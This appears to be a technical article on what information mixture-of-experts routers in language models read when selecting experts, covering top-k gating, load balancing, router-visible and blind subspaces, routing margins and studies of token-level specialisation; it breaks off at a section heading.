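# What information mixture-of-experts routers read when choosing experts

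## How a mixture-of-experts layer chooses its experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that predicts text using only a small part of its parameters for each token (a word, word fragment or punctuation mark). Like other large language models, it is a transformer, which splits text into tokens, turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, every layer contains one feed-forward network, a block of weights that processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them.

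MoE models are attractive because they can match a dense model's performance with less computation. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, trained a dense model and an MoE model that both use 1.3 billion parameters per token. The MoE model matched the dense model's final performance after about a third as many training tokens and in about half the time, but it had to hold 6.9 billion parameters in memory. The idea is much older than language models. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, trace it to early adaptive systems that divided the input space among specialised models. It is now the usual design for large models. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, found that the ten leading models with published architectures on one public ranking were all MoEs.

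Routing produces a discrete record of which experts processed each token, but researchers disagree about what that record reflects. Studies have found correlations, often weak, between experts and topic, part of speech or position in the text. The evidence gives little support to the intuitive idea that each expert specializes in a subject, such as medicine or code.

### One token through one layer

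The model carries a vector for each token from layer to layer, called the residual stream. In OLMoE-1B-7B, this vector has 2,048 entries. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same for every occurrence of a given token, such as "bank". Each attention and expert block then adds its output to the vector, so by the tenth layer it is the sum of the embedding and all the earlier blocks' outputs.

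Within a layer, attention runs before the router. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so if "river" appears a few words before "bank", the vector for "bank" can include some trace of it. The router's input therefore contains some context even in the first layer.

The model then normalises the residual stream vector. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the common arrangement, which is root mean square normalisation before each attention block and each MoE block. This step divides the vector by the typical size of its entries. Doubling the whole residual stream therefore leaves the router's input practically unchanged, because normalisation keeps the vector's direction and discards its length.

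The router multiplies the normalised vector $x$ by a matrix $R$ with one row $r_i$ per expert:

$$s_i = r_i \cdot x$$

The router logit of expert $i$, $s_i$, is high when $x$ points in a direction similar to $r_i$. The router has no hidden layer and no memory of earlier choices, and other tokens affect its logits only through what attention has already added to $x$. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the router matrix has 64 × 2,048 = 131,072 weights, while the experts in the same layer have roughly 400 million.

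Top-k selection keeps the $k$ experts with the highest logits and skips the rest. Each selected expert $E_i$ processes $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights $g_i$:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{Top-}k(s)} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

The sum $y$ goes back into the residual stream, and the next layer starts with its own attention and its own router.

Developers turn logits into weights in different ways. Muennighoff and colleagues apply a softmax (exponentiate each logit, then divide by the total) over all 64 experts and keep the values of the top eight. OpenAI applies the softmax to the selected experts only. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses sigmoid gates, which map each logit to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Suppose four experts have logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. The top two experts get weights of 0.64 and 0.24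 from a softmax over all four, 0.73 and 0.27 from a softmax over those two, and 0.88 and 0.73 from sigmoids. Softmax and sigmoid both preserve the order of the logits, so all three methods select the same two experts and differ only in how much each one contributes.

Two other designs do change the choice of experts. Early sparse MoEs added random noise to the scores before selection, which according to Zhang and colleagues encouraged exploration and kept a few experts from dominating early in training. OLMoE's layer equation has no noise term, so the same vector always gets the same experts. In the second design, expert choice, each expert selects a fixed number of tokens from the sequence, instead of each token selecting its experts. This balances the load perfectly but fits poorly with text generation, where the model processes one token at a time.

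A single selection of experts can carry a lot of information because a layer can have many possible selections. The older Mixtral model activates 2 of 8 experts, which gives 28 possible selections per layer. OLMoE-1B-7B activates 8 of 64, which gives 4,426,165,368.

### Shared experts and load balancing

Some models add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Designers hope these experts will absorb common knowledge and leave the routed experts free to specialise, but there is little evidence that they help. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced one of four active routed experts with a shared one, performance was slightly worse, and the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports no measurable quality gain from a shared expert at its model's scale. Shared experts provide no data on how routers choose, because the router does not select them.

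Load balancing matters far more. Without it, routers tend to collapse onto a few favourites. In a training run that Muennighoff and colleagues made without balancing, the first MoE layer initially sent all tokens to one expert and later brought a second into use, while most of the others stayed idle. The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss,

$$L_{LB} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ the routing probability that expert $i$ receives. The term is large when the same few experts have both. *GLM-4.5* relies mainly on a different device: a bias for each expert, added to its score for the selection. *Function Over Form* (2026) describes the rule, which adjusts each bias in proportion to the gap between the expert's load and an even share. Once training ends the biases are constants. They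 tilt the choice in the same way for every token and carry no information about any particular one.

Balancing also makes the findings below harder to interpret. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde argue in *RouterInterp* (2026) that if a batch of training text covers only a few topics, a loss that penalises uneven use of experts pushes tokens from the same topic onto different experts. The argument is theoretical, but it could apply even to OLMoE, whose batches hold 1,024 sequences, because the ordinary loss is computed on the slice of the batch that each group of processors holds, and a slice can cover few topics. For this reason, Qwen3 uses a loss over the global batch to encourage specialisation (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). So when experts don't line up with topics, the training objective may be part of the cause, and the mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems about what a linear map could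 pick out.

### The models behind the evidence

Most of the detailed studies use a handful of models with public weights. The figures below come from the overview by Ye and colleagues, the developers' reports and, for the shared experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025). "Width" is the number of entries in the residual stream.

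| Model | MoE layers | Width | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 2,048 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 2,880 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 2,048 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 45 | 4,096 | 128 | 8 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite and GLM-4.5-Air each have one further layer that uses an ordinary dense network and does no routing. In every model, the router's input vector has many times more entries than there are experts, so the router reduces thousands of entries to a few dozen scores.

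### Overlap, probes and interventions

The simplest way to compare two routing decisions is to count the experts they share. Jaccard similarity measures this overlap by dividing that count by the number of distinct experts in the two selections combined. It ranges from 0 when the selections share no experts to 1 when they are identical.

The similarity between two expert selections means little unless it is compared with the similarity expected by chance. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which activates 8 of 256 routed experts. If two such selections are drawn at random, each expert in one has an 8/256 chance of appearing in the other, so the two share 8 × 8/256 = 0.25 experts on average. Together they contain 16 − 0.25 = 15.75 distinct experts, which gives a similarity of 0.25/15.75, or about 0.016. (The exact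 average of the ratio is slightly higher, about 0.017.) The same calculation gives about 0.07 for OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, 0.05 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and 0.03 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air. A similarity of 0.07 is therefore at chance level in OLMoE-1B-7B but more than four times chance level in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

These values assume that every expert processes the same number of tokens. If expert $i$ processes a fraction $p_i$ of all tokens, two unrelated tokens share $\sum p_i^2$ experts on average. This sum is smallest when the load is even, so these values are minimums. In an OLMoE layer that used only half its experts, unrelated tokens would share two experts instead of one. The average overlap between randomly paired real tokens is therefore a safer baseline.

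Papers also differ in what they divide the number of shared experts by when comparing two selections. Muennighoff and colleagues divide by $k$, the number of experts selected per token, so two random selections of eight experts from 64 score 12.5% on average. Jaccard similarity divides by the number of distinct experts in the two selections combined, so two selections of eight that share four experts score 33%, compared with 50% when dividing by $k$. Muennighoff and colleagues used their measure to compare the routing of the same tokens at different stages of training. They found that after 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the selected experts already matched those selected at the end of training. Other studies record only the top-1 expert, the one with the highest logit.

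A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal activations or from its routing record. For example, a probe might use the residual stream to predict which expert the router will choose, or use the experts chosen for a text's tokens to predict the text's topic. High accuracy on new data shows that the probe's input contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, because predicting one of 32 experts is easier than predicting one of 128.

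In an intervention, researchers alter the prompt or the model's internal activations and recompute the routing to see whether the selection of experts changes. They can swap a word in the prompt, delete the output of an attention block or push the residual stream in a chosen direction. Some studies only estimate the effect of an intervention. Lasy and colleagues, for example, approximate how removing an interpretable feature would affect an expert's selection. However, a heavy edit can put the model into a state that no real text produces, and its response may then be weak evidence of how it normally operates.

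### Predicting the routing, decoding it and changing it

Saying that routing "depends on" a property can mean that the property predicts which experts are chosen, that the property can be inferred from the chosen experts, or that changing the property changes which experts are chosen. Papers on routing often conflate these meanings.

A token's property can predict its expert much more reliably than the expert predicts the property. Suppose 1% of tokens are digits, every digit goes to expert 5, and expert 5 processes 12.5% of all tokens, as it would in a balanced OLMoE layer. A digit is then certain to reach expert 5, but a token that reaches expert 5 has only an 8% chance of being a digit. The specialisation scores that Muennighoff and colleagues report measure how well a property predicts an expert. They give the share of tokens from a domain, or of occurrences of one vocabulary entry, that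 reaches a given expert. An expert can score 100% for a property even if nearly all the tokens it processes lack that property. Decoding a property from expert choices works better when a probe receives all the selected experts from many layers at once, so a property can be easy to recover from the full set of choices even if no individual expert represents it.

Neither of these shows what moves the logits. The clearest demonstration comes from Ye and colleagues, who split the residual stream into a part that the router's weights respond to and a remainder that contributes exactly zero to every logit. The remainder cannot affect the choice of expert, yet a probe on it alone still predicted the top-1 expert correctly about 67% of the time, because the two parts vary together across real text.

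The same paper is less strict in its appendix, which reports probes trained on the 2% of residual-stream entries with the largest average magnitude. In OLMoE-1B-7B, these roughly 40 entries are enough for a probe to predict the top-1 expert about half the time, and the paper calls this subspace "causally sufficient" to drive the decision. But probes trained on recorded activations show only that these entries predict the choice. Showing sufficiency would require erasing the other 98% of entries, running the actual router on the rest and checking that it selects the same experts.

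An intervention can change a router's logits without changing which experts it selects, because selection depends only on which logits are highest. In an OLMoE layer, for example, an intervention may shift all 64 logits and still leave the same eight on top. An unchanged selection therefore does not prove that the intervention had no effect on the router. Checking for an effect requires examining the logits themselves and the routing margin, which is the distance between an expert's logit and the cut-off for selection.

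## The router as a linear reading of the residual stream

Because every router logit is a dot product, the router's weights alone determine which changes to the residual stream can affect the choice of experts in a layer. Identifying these changes doesn't require training a probe or running the model on text. Experiments are needed to find out which of them matter in a trained model, and the evidence on that is more mixed.

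### Visible and blind parts

Ye and colleagues derive the split from the singular value decomposition of the router matrix, which writes $R$ as a product of three simpler matrices:

$$R = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of unit length in the router's input space. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds each direction's singular value, a positive number that measures how strongly the router responds to that direction. $U$ distributes these responses over the experts. There are no more directions than experts, and together the directions span the row space of $R$, the set of all weighted sums of the experts' rows.

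The projector $P = VV^\top$ keeps whatever part of a vector lies in the row space, so it splits the router's input $x$ in two:

$$x_{\text{vis}} = P x, \qquad x_{\text{blind}} = (I - P)\,x$$

The router-blind part contributes nothing to any logit for any token, because $V^\top (I - VV^\top) = V^\top - V^\top = 0$. In OLMoE-1B-7B, at most 64 of the 2,048 dimensions (about 3%) are visible to the router. The maximum share is about 1% in gpt-oss-20b and 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

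The split between visible and blind directions is exact but binary, so a direction with a tiny singular value counts as visible even if a large movement along it barely changes the router logits. A direction is also blind only with respect to one router. The selected experts process the whole vector, and later layers can turn a blind difference into one that their own routers respond to. *RARE* (2026) describes a method for steering a model's behaviour by editing its activations. The method projects each edit onto the blind directions, which leaves the router logits of the edited layer unchanged. Because the edit can still affect later routers, the method also removes the visible part of the accumulated deviation at each later layer that it protects.

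Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content", partly because they found more of a token's identity, language and position in the blind part. The names are a little misleading, since the experts receive the visible part too.

### Only differences between experts count

Not every part of the input that is "visible" to the router can change which experts it selects. For example, suppose a toy router has three input coordinates, $k = 1$, and two experts with rows $r_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ and $r_2 = (1, -1, 0)$, and the input is $x = (4, 1, 5)$.

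| Toy input | Logit of expert 1 | Logit of expert 2 | Selected expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 5), the original | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| (9, 1, 5), coordinate 1 raised | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| (4, −1, 5), coordinate 2 reversed | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| (4, 1, 50), coordinate 3 raised | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The visible part of the original input is (4, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). Coordinate 1 is visible because it moves both logits, but it moves them equally, so only coordinate 2 can change which logit is higher.

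The general version of this argument subtracts the average row $\bar r$ from every row of the router matrix. This lowers all of a token's logits by the same amount, $\bar r \cdot x$, so their order stays the same. The centred rows add up to zero, so any one of them follows from the others, and with $E$ experts they span at most $E - 1$ dimensions. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, measured exactly $E - 1$ dimensions in four models: 15 for 16 experts, 31 for 32, 61 for 62 and 63 for 64. When they recomputed the routing from these dimensions alone, every model selected the same experts.

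The one dimension lost out of 64 may hold much of the visible part. In the toy input, coordinate 1 accounts for 16 of the 17 units of squared length in the visible part but does not affect the selection. Ye and colleagues do not centre the router, so their visible part includes the common direction. If the component along that direction is large in real models, it could dominate comparisons of visible parts, such as cosine similarities and clusters, without affecting the choice of expert.

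Raising all the logits equally can still change how much each selected expert contributes. It leaves softmax weights unchanged but moves every sigmoid weight closer to 1.

For a given token, whether a change in the logits alters the selection depends on how close the experts are to the cut-off. The routing margin of an expert is its logit minus the $k$-th largest logit among the other experts:

$$m_i = s_i - \text{$k$-th largest of } \{s_j : j \neq i\}$$

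When a router selects the $k$ experts with the highest logits, an expert's margin is its logit minus the $k$-th highest logit among the other experts. The margin is positive if the router selects the expert and negative if it does not. With logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 and $k = 2$, the four margins are 2, 1, −1 and −2. If the other logits stay fixed, the first expert's logit can fall by almost 2 and the router will still select that expert.

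Labzin and colleagues define one margin per token as the gap between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th highest logits. This equals the smallest positive margin, here 1. They prove that the selection cannot change if every centred logit moves by less than half the gap. In the worst case, the weakest selected expert's logit falls by nearly half the gap and the strongest rejected expert's logit rises by nearly half, but their order stays the same. Because the gap can differ between tokens, the same disturbance can change the experts selected for one token but not for another. For a small disturbance, the direction that matters most is the difference between the weakest selected expert's row and the strongest rejected expert's row.

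### Normalisation and bias

The router does not receive the residual stream directly. If $h$ is the residual stream before root mean square normalisation, $D$ its width and $G$ a diagonal matrix with the learned gain that models usually apply to each entry, the logits are

$$s = \frac{R\,G\,h}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert h_{\text{vis}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h_{\text{blind}} \rVert^2}{D}}$$

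The gains change which directions reach the router, so the visible part of $h$ is now the part in the row space of $RG$. Ye and colleagues write the logits as the router matrix times the residual stream and leave normalisation out of the formula. Their guarantee that the blind part contributes nothing holds for the vector the router actually multiplies.

Before normalisation, the blind part affects the logits only through $\rho$, so a larger blind part shrinks them all by the same factor. Their order stays the same, so the router selects the same experts, but the softmax weights become more even. For example, halving logits of 5 and 3 changes the weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.73 and 0.27. Margins also shrink, which makes raw margins hard to compare between layers or models.

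A bias breaks this invariance, because normalisation rescales the dot products but not the bias. Suppose the toy router's dot products are 5 and 3 after normalisation, and expert 2 has a bias of 1.5. The router selects expert 1, by 5 to 4.5. Now suppose the third coordinate of the residual stream, which lies in the router's blind part, grows from 5 to about 12.3, doubling the length of the whole vector. After normalisation, the other two coordinates are half as large as before, so the dot products fall to 2.5 and 1.5, and the router selects expert 2, by 3 to 2.5.

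This matters for models that use biases to balance load across experts. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, train one such model, in which the biases affect which experts are selected but not how their outputs are weighted. Even constant biases have more effect on the selection when a token's logits are small. If a model adds its biases after a sigmoid, the common direction, which shifts all the logits equally, can also affect the choice. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give sigmoid values of 0.88 and 0.50, and adding a bias of 0.1 to the second expert doesn't change their order. If both logits rise by 3, the values become 0.99 and 0.95, and the same bias reverses the order.

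So the blind part of the router's actual input has strictly no influence on selection. The same is true of the blind part of the unnormalised residual stream only if there is no bias.

### Large activations and large router weights

Within the visible part, trained routers appear to rely heavily on entries of the residual stream that are already large. For each layer, Ye and colleagues averaged each entry's absolute value over about 500,000 tokens and compared it with the average absolute weight that the router's rows give to that entry. The correlation averages about 0.6 over six models. In the layers they list, it ranges from 0.11 in an early layer of GLM-4.5-Air to 0.87 in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and it never exceeds 0.56 in gpt-oss-20b, so they go too far in describing it as strong in all models and layers.

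Across the six models, Ye and colleagues' probes on the largest 2% of entries predicted the top-1 expert with 31–78% accuracy, compared with 1–6% for probes on a random 2%. The lowest figures come from GLM-4.5-Air, which has 128 experts per layer, and the highest from gpt-oss-20b, which has 32, so the range partly reflects the number of experts. In the middle layer of each model, accuracy levelled off after the largest 2–5% of entries. Ye and colleagues conclude that routers amplify entries that are already large instead of combining many small ones. They also claim that the large entries are causally sufficient for routing, but the probes show only that these entries predict the router's choice.

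The correlation is also weaker evidence for amplification than it looks, because it measures how large an entry is, and the router can only tell tokens apart using entries that vary. An entry that is 50 for every token adds a constant to each logit, like a bias. The average weight also includes whatever the experts' rows have in common. In the toy router, coordinate 1 has an average absolute weight of 1 and a large activation, but it cannot affect the choice. A better test would repeat the calculation with centred rows and use each entry's variation instead of its size.

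Labzin and colleagues compared the directions of the centred router with an equal number of principal components, the directions along which the residual stream varies most. For each set, they trained a decoder of the same size to reconstruct the router logits. The decoders recovered about 99% or more of the selected experts from the router's directions in all four models. They recovered fewer from the principal components: 80% in the Granite model, 67% in OLMoE, 59% in an IBM model with shared experts and 41% in Phi-tiny-MoE. The principal components therefore carry a good deal of information about the choice, but far from all of it. Top-1 probes are likely to hide this, because the top expert's logit is usually further above the cut-off than that of the last expert selected.

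### Similar inputs, similar experts

Two tokens with nearly the same router input must have nearly the same logits, whatever the input represents. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, use this to argue that expert specialisation comes from the way a model arranges its hidden states, meaning here the vectors that enter the router, and that the routing mechanism adds nothing of its own. Their central result bounds the distance between two tokens' logits. Let $\Pi_q$ be the projector onto the $q$ strongest directions in a sample of hidden states. Then

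$$\lVert R(x_i - x_j)\rVert \le \lVert R\,\Pi_q\rVert\,\lVert \Pi_q(x_i - x_j)\rVert + \lVert R(I-\Pi_q)(x_i - x_j)\rVert$$

The factor $\lVert R\,\Pi_q\rVert$ is the most the router can stretch any difference along those $q$ directions. The last term covers all the weaker directions. The argument assumes that hidden states vary mostly along the strong directions. The last term is then negligible, so hidden states that are close along the strong directions have similar logits.

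To test this, Wang and colleagues took 16 web texts and compared all pairs of tokens in the middle layer of five models. Plots of logit distance against hidden-state distance were triangular, because pairs with similar hidden states always had similar logits, while pairs with different hidden states only sometimes did. A second test compared whole sequences, 100 of web text and 100 of mathematics. Sequences with similar average hidden states tended to use the same experts at similar rates. Pairs from different datasets had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same dataset, which would explain why texts from different domains tend to use different experts.

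The abstract goes further, calling hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The bound supports only sufficiency, and the triangles contradict necessity. Two hidden states can differ greatly in the parts the router does not read and still have identical logits.

Sufficiency also needs a qualification, because close logits can still fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues show that the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 directions in DeepSeek-V2-Lite capture nearly all of the distance between hidden states, which seems to support the assumption behind the bound. But when they kept only the 1,200 strongest directions in the tenth layer of several models, the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens, though the top-ranked expert was much more stable. Some of these changes may only be selected experts swapping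 ranks, but the result still suggests that directions that contribute little to distance can decide which experts fill the last few places.

The test on token pairs can also show only so much. The inequality holds for any matrix, including a random one, so the lower corner of each triangle mostly confirms the algebra. The router also helps shape the geometry it reads, because its rows determine which differences between hidden states affect its output, and during training its errors feed back into the layers that produce those states. Wang and colleagues did find that trained routers are aligned with the main directions of ordinary text. When they shuffled or reversed the tokens in a text, the alignment weakened and the router's highest softmax probability fell.

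In theory, training a router only to balance load should make its choice of experts independent of the direction that hidden states share. Suppose that each hidden state in a batch is a shared vector $\mu$ plus an individual part that averages to zero over the batch. If the logits are small, softmax is approximately linear, and the average routing probabilities are even only if $R\mu$ has nearly the same value for every expert. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, tokens' hidden states become more alike with depth, and the router responds only weakly to the direction they share. Two models trained without such a loss, Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, do not show this suppression. However, they were also trained with a different optimiser, and in Trinity-Mini the hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so there is less for the router to suppress. The comparison is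 therefore consistent with the theory but does not isolate the effect of the loss.

The amplification finding from Ye and colleagues is that routers put large weights on the strongest entries, while Wang and colleagues report a weak response to the strongest shared direction in the same two models, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Both findings can be right because an entry is one coordinate and a direction combines many. For example, a router row with weights (1, −1) on two large entries gives both a substantial weight, but its response to an input that raises both equally is zero.

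### Routing on fixed coordinates

If the rest of the model adapts to its router, the router may not need to learn much. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, tested this by removing the router matrix and using fixed coordinates of the hidden state as the logits, one per expert. With eight experts, for example, the last eight coordinates can serve as the logits. The visible part is then those coordinates, and training has to get the earlier layers to write useful information there. In 12-layer models with eight experts per layer and $k = 2$, trained three times each, the average validation loss was 2.712 with fixed coordinates and 2.711 with a learned router. A frozen random projection also worked well, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 27.0 on Wikipedia text, compared with 26.7 for a learned router and 27.4 for the last eight coordinates. Choosing experts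 at random for each token raised perplexity to 34.6, so the choice has to depend on the input. These experiments cover models of at most 2 billion parameters, and the main runs used no load-balancing loss, which left some of the learned router's experts almost idle. In a smaller comparison that included such a loss, with one run per method, the learned router did better, at 2.821 against 2.833. Learned routers may therefore have a modest advantage in ordinary training, and most of the useful organisation can arise in the layers before the router.

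This makes it harder to explain a router by its weights alone. The directions it reads may have no special meaning before training and acquire one because the model learns to place information there.

### How routers and experts come to match

In a standard model, a router row and its expert also develop together. Ahrac and colleagues trace this to the gradients, the adjustments that training makes to each weight. A logit is $s_i = r_i \cdot x$, so the gradient for the row $r_i$ is a multiple of $x$. The first matrices of expert $i$ also multiply $x$, so the gradient for each of their rows is also a multiple of $x$. If the token does not go to expert $i$, the prediction loss changes neither the router row nor the expert. Over training, both therefore accumulate weighted sums of the inputs that the expert has processed. Ahrac and colleagues call the resulting alignment geometric coupling.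 The derivation makes alignment likely but does not guarantee it, because the coefficients in the two sums can differ, even in sign, and the AdamW optimiser that most developers use rescales each coordinate separately.

The evidence comes from running 1,000 titles of Wikipedia articles through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In all three models, a higher router logit among selected experts went with a stronger response in the expert's two input matrices, called gate and up. A stricter test compares selected and unselected experts for the same token, so the result can't be explained by some tokens producing large values everywhere. In OLMoE, selected experts had stronger responses in both matrices in all 16 layers. In Qwen3, they had stronger gate responses in all 48 layers, but stronger up responses in only 13. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed nearly the opposite pattern, with stronger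 up responses in 39 of 40 layers and stronger gate responses in 22.

An experiment on OLMoE bears on the names "control" and "content". Ahrac and colleagues left the selected experts and their weights unchanged, but removed from each expert's input the component along its own router row. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical direction perpendicular to the router row. In the remaining layer, the loss fell slightly. The expert therefore also uses in its computation the direction that helps to select it. Of the 33 directions they tested, however, the router's was the most damaging to remove in only one layer, so it is important to the expert but not uniquely important.

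Balancing losses interfere with this process because they send a gradient to every router row for every token, including the rows of unselected experts. Ahrac and colleagues trained two versions of a billion-parameter model, balancing one with a loss and the other with biases. The average cosine similarity between router rows was about 0.6 in each of the three layers they examined in the version with the loss, compared with 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 in the version with biases. They interpret the higher similarity as a collapse that leaves the router with less information to separate experts.

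That conclusion does not follow from the cosines. Changing the toy router's rows to (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8 but leaves the difference between the two logits unchanged for every input. A large common component raises the cosine similarity between rows without affecting top-k selection. Such a component is also consistent with the analysis by Wang and colleagues, which predicts that balancing equalises the experts' responses to a shared direction. In Ahrac and colleagues' own runs, training perplexity was only slightly higher with the loss (15.09) than with biases (15.01). Cosines between centred rows would show whether the router had lost the ability to distinguish experts.

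To test how well accumulation works alone, Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned rows with running averages of the inputs each expert had received. This router receives no gradients and assigns tokens by their cosine similarity to the averages, plus a balancing bias. Training perplexity rose by only 2.6%, from 15.01 to 15.40. The increase was concentrated on rare tokens and on tokens near the cut-off between experts, where an average of typical inputs is least informative. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that tracking such averages is a substantial part of what learned routers do. The success of Self-Routing and of frozen random projections weakens that conclusion. It shows that models can adapt to very different routers, so a router built from averages can work well even if learned routers do something else.

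Coupling does not imply that experts divide the input space into separate regions. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, fitted a 128-dimensional subspace to the router inputs that each expert received. In six models, the distance between different experts' subspaces was about the same as the distance between a single expert's subspace and those of small neighbourhoods among its own tokens. The selected experts still suited their tokens. In all 18 layers examined, replacing them with other experts of similar load increased the part of the input that the experts' subspaces failed to capture, by a median of 28%.

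The overlap between experts' subspaces is less surprising given that a router's scores depend on only a small part of its input. A subspace fitted to the full input mostly describes directions that don't affect those scores, so two experts can have similar subspaces even if the router separates their tokens cleanly along a few directions that do. The overlap measure also subtracts each expert's average input before comparing directions, which removes the difference between averages, one of the simplest differences a linear router can detect.

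## How much of the choice the token itself decides

The simplest property a router could respond to is which token it is processing. The router's input combines the token's fixed embedding $e_t$ with a contribution $c$ from earlier blocks that varies with the context. Apart from the rescaling in normalisation, the logit of expert $i$ is therefore a sum of two terms:

$$s_i \propto r_i \cdot e_t + r_i \cdot c$$

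If the first term separated the experts much more strongly than the second, every occurrence of a token would go to the same experts, and a lookup table could replace the router. Token identity can also affect the choice through the second term, because earlier blocks process the embedding too.

### OpenMoE's claim

The best-known claim that token identity dominates the choice of expert comes from Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who trained and released a series of MoE models in *OpenMoE*. The main model has 8 billion parameters and 24 layers. Every sixth layer is an MoE layer, where the router selects two of 32 experts for each token and an ordinary feed-forward network also processes every token. Xue and colleagues plotted the share of tokens that each expert received, by default in the third of the four MoE layers, because they saw no significant differences between layers.

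When Xue and colleagues sorted text by source, such as books or code, most experts received similar shares from each. Languages differed more, with simplified and traditional Chinese both going disproportionately to experts 5 and 16, and Japanese and Korean to expert 14. But different languages also consist largely of different tokens, so they then sorted by token and found very strong concentration. The token "ed" ends both "preferred" and "led", and "an" can be an article or the start of "another", yet each went mostly to a few experts. They called this "context-independent specialization" and concluded that the model routes by token identity instead of high-level meaning.

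To check more of the vocabulary, Xue and colleagues measured the standard deviation of each token's routing shares across the 32 experts. It is zero if a token's occurrences are spread evenly over the experts and about 12 percentage points if they always go to the same two. Most tokens had a fairly large standard deviation, and the values were generally larger for tokens than for positions in the text. The analysis left out tokens with 128 or fewer occurrences, whose shares are noisy. Random routing would produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point for a token just above that limit, so sampling noise cannot explain strong concentration.

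They also listed each expert's top ten tokens. Expert 31's list includes "can", "will" and "would", and expert 30's includes "have", "has" and "had". Expert 21 received more code and mathematics than most other experts, and its list includes "=" and the newline character, which are common in both. An expert that appears to specialize in a subject may therefore be specializing in certain tokens.

However, the lists are weaker evidence than they look, because they reflect both how common a token is and how strongly it is tied to the expert. A very common token can reach an expert's top ten even if only a small share of its occurrences go to that expert. The newline appears on at least 26 of the 32 lists and "the" on 11, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that a token always goes to the same expert whatever the context.

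Xue and colleagues also found that the tokens they tracked kept almost the same experts from one checkpoint to the next, even after the training data and objective changed. They infer that routing settles during the warm-up at the start of training. But they saved checkpoints only every 200 billion tokens, so the earliest one comes nearly a fifth of the way through training. Stable routing caused a problem in this model because each expert could process only a limited number of tokens. In a text with many newlines, the experts for newlines could reach this limit, and those experts would not process later tokens routed to them.

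Based on these findings, Xue and colleagues suggested removing the trainable router after warm-up and computing the feed-forward layer directly from the block's input, without waiting for the attention output.

### What the plots leave open

*Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues, 2026) raises three objections to this analysis. The analysis added up routing over a whole dataset without checking whether individual occurrences of a token got the same experts in different contexts, reported only one layer, and never compared different tokens in the same context.

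Strong concentration does imply overlap, so the objection about individual occurrences is only partly right. Two random occurrences of a token share $\sum p_i^2$ experts on average, by the overlap formula given earlier, where $p_i$ is now the fraction of that token's occurrences that use expert $i$. Suppose a token uses four experts, each for half of its occurrences. A plot over 32 experts would show four tall bars and look highly specialised, and two occurrences would share one expert on average, eight times the chance level of 0.125. Context could still decide which two of the four experts process each occurrence. The plots therefore show that token identity narrows the choice, but not how much of it remains for context.

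The restriction to one layer also matters, because Hayashi and colleagues found that in another model, occurrences of the same token shared the most experts in the first layer. OpenMoE was also weak, scoring about 26% on a four-option test, so its hidden states may have held less usable context than those of stronger models.

Xue and colleagues found the pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral. They suggest that Mixtral differs because its developers probably started from a trained dense model and copied that model's feed-forward networks to make the experts. The experts would then be similar to one another, and the hidden states would already represent context when the router began to learn. This is plausible, but their evidence for Mixtral's origin is a social-media post.

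Mixtral does show some token effects. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that indentation tokens in code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers, and that the word "self" in Python often went through one expert even though it consists of several tokens. Routing by vocabulary entry alone does not explain the second pattern, because those tokens are different entries.

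### Vocabulary patterns in other models

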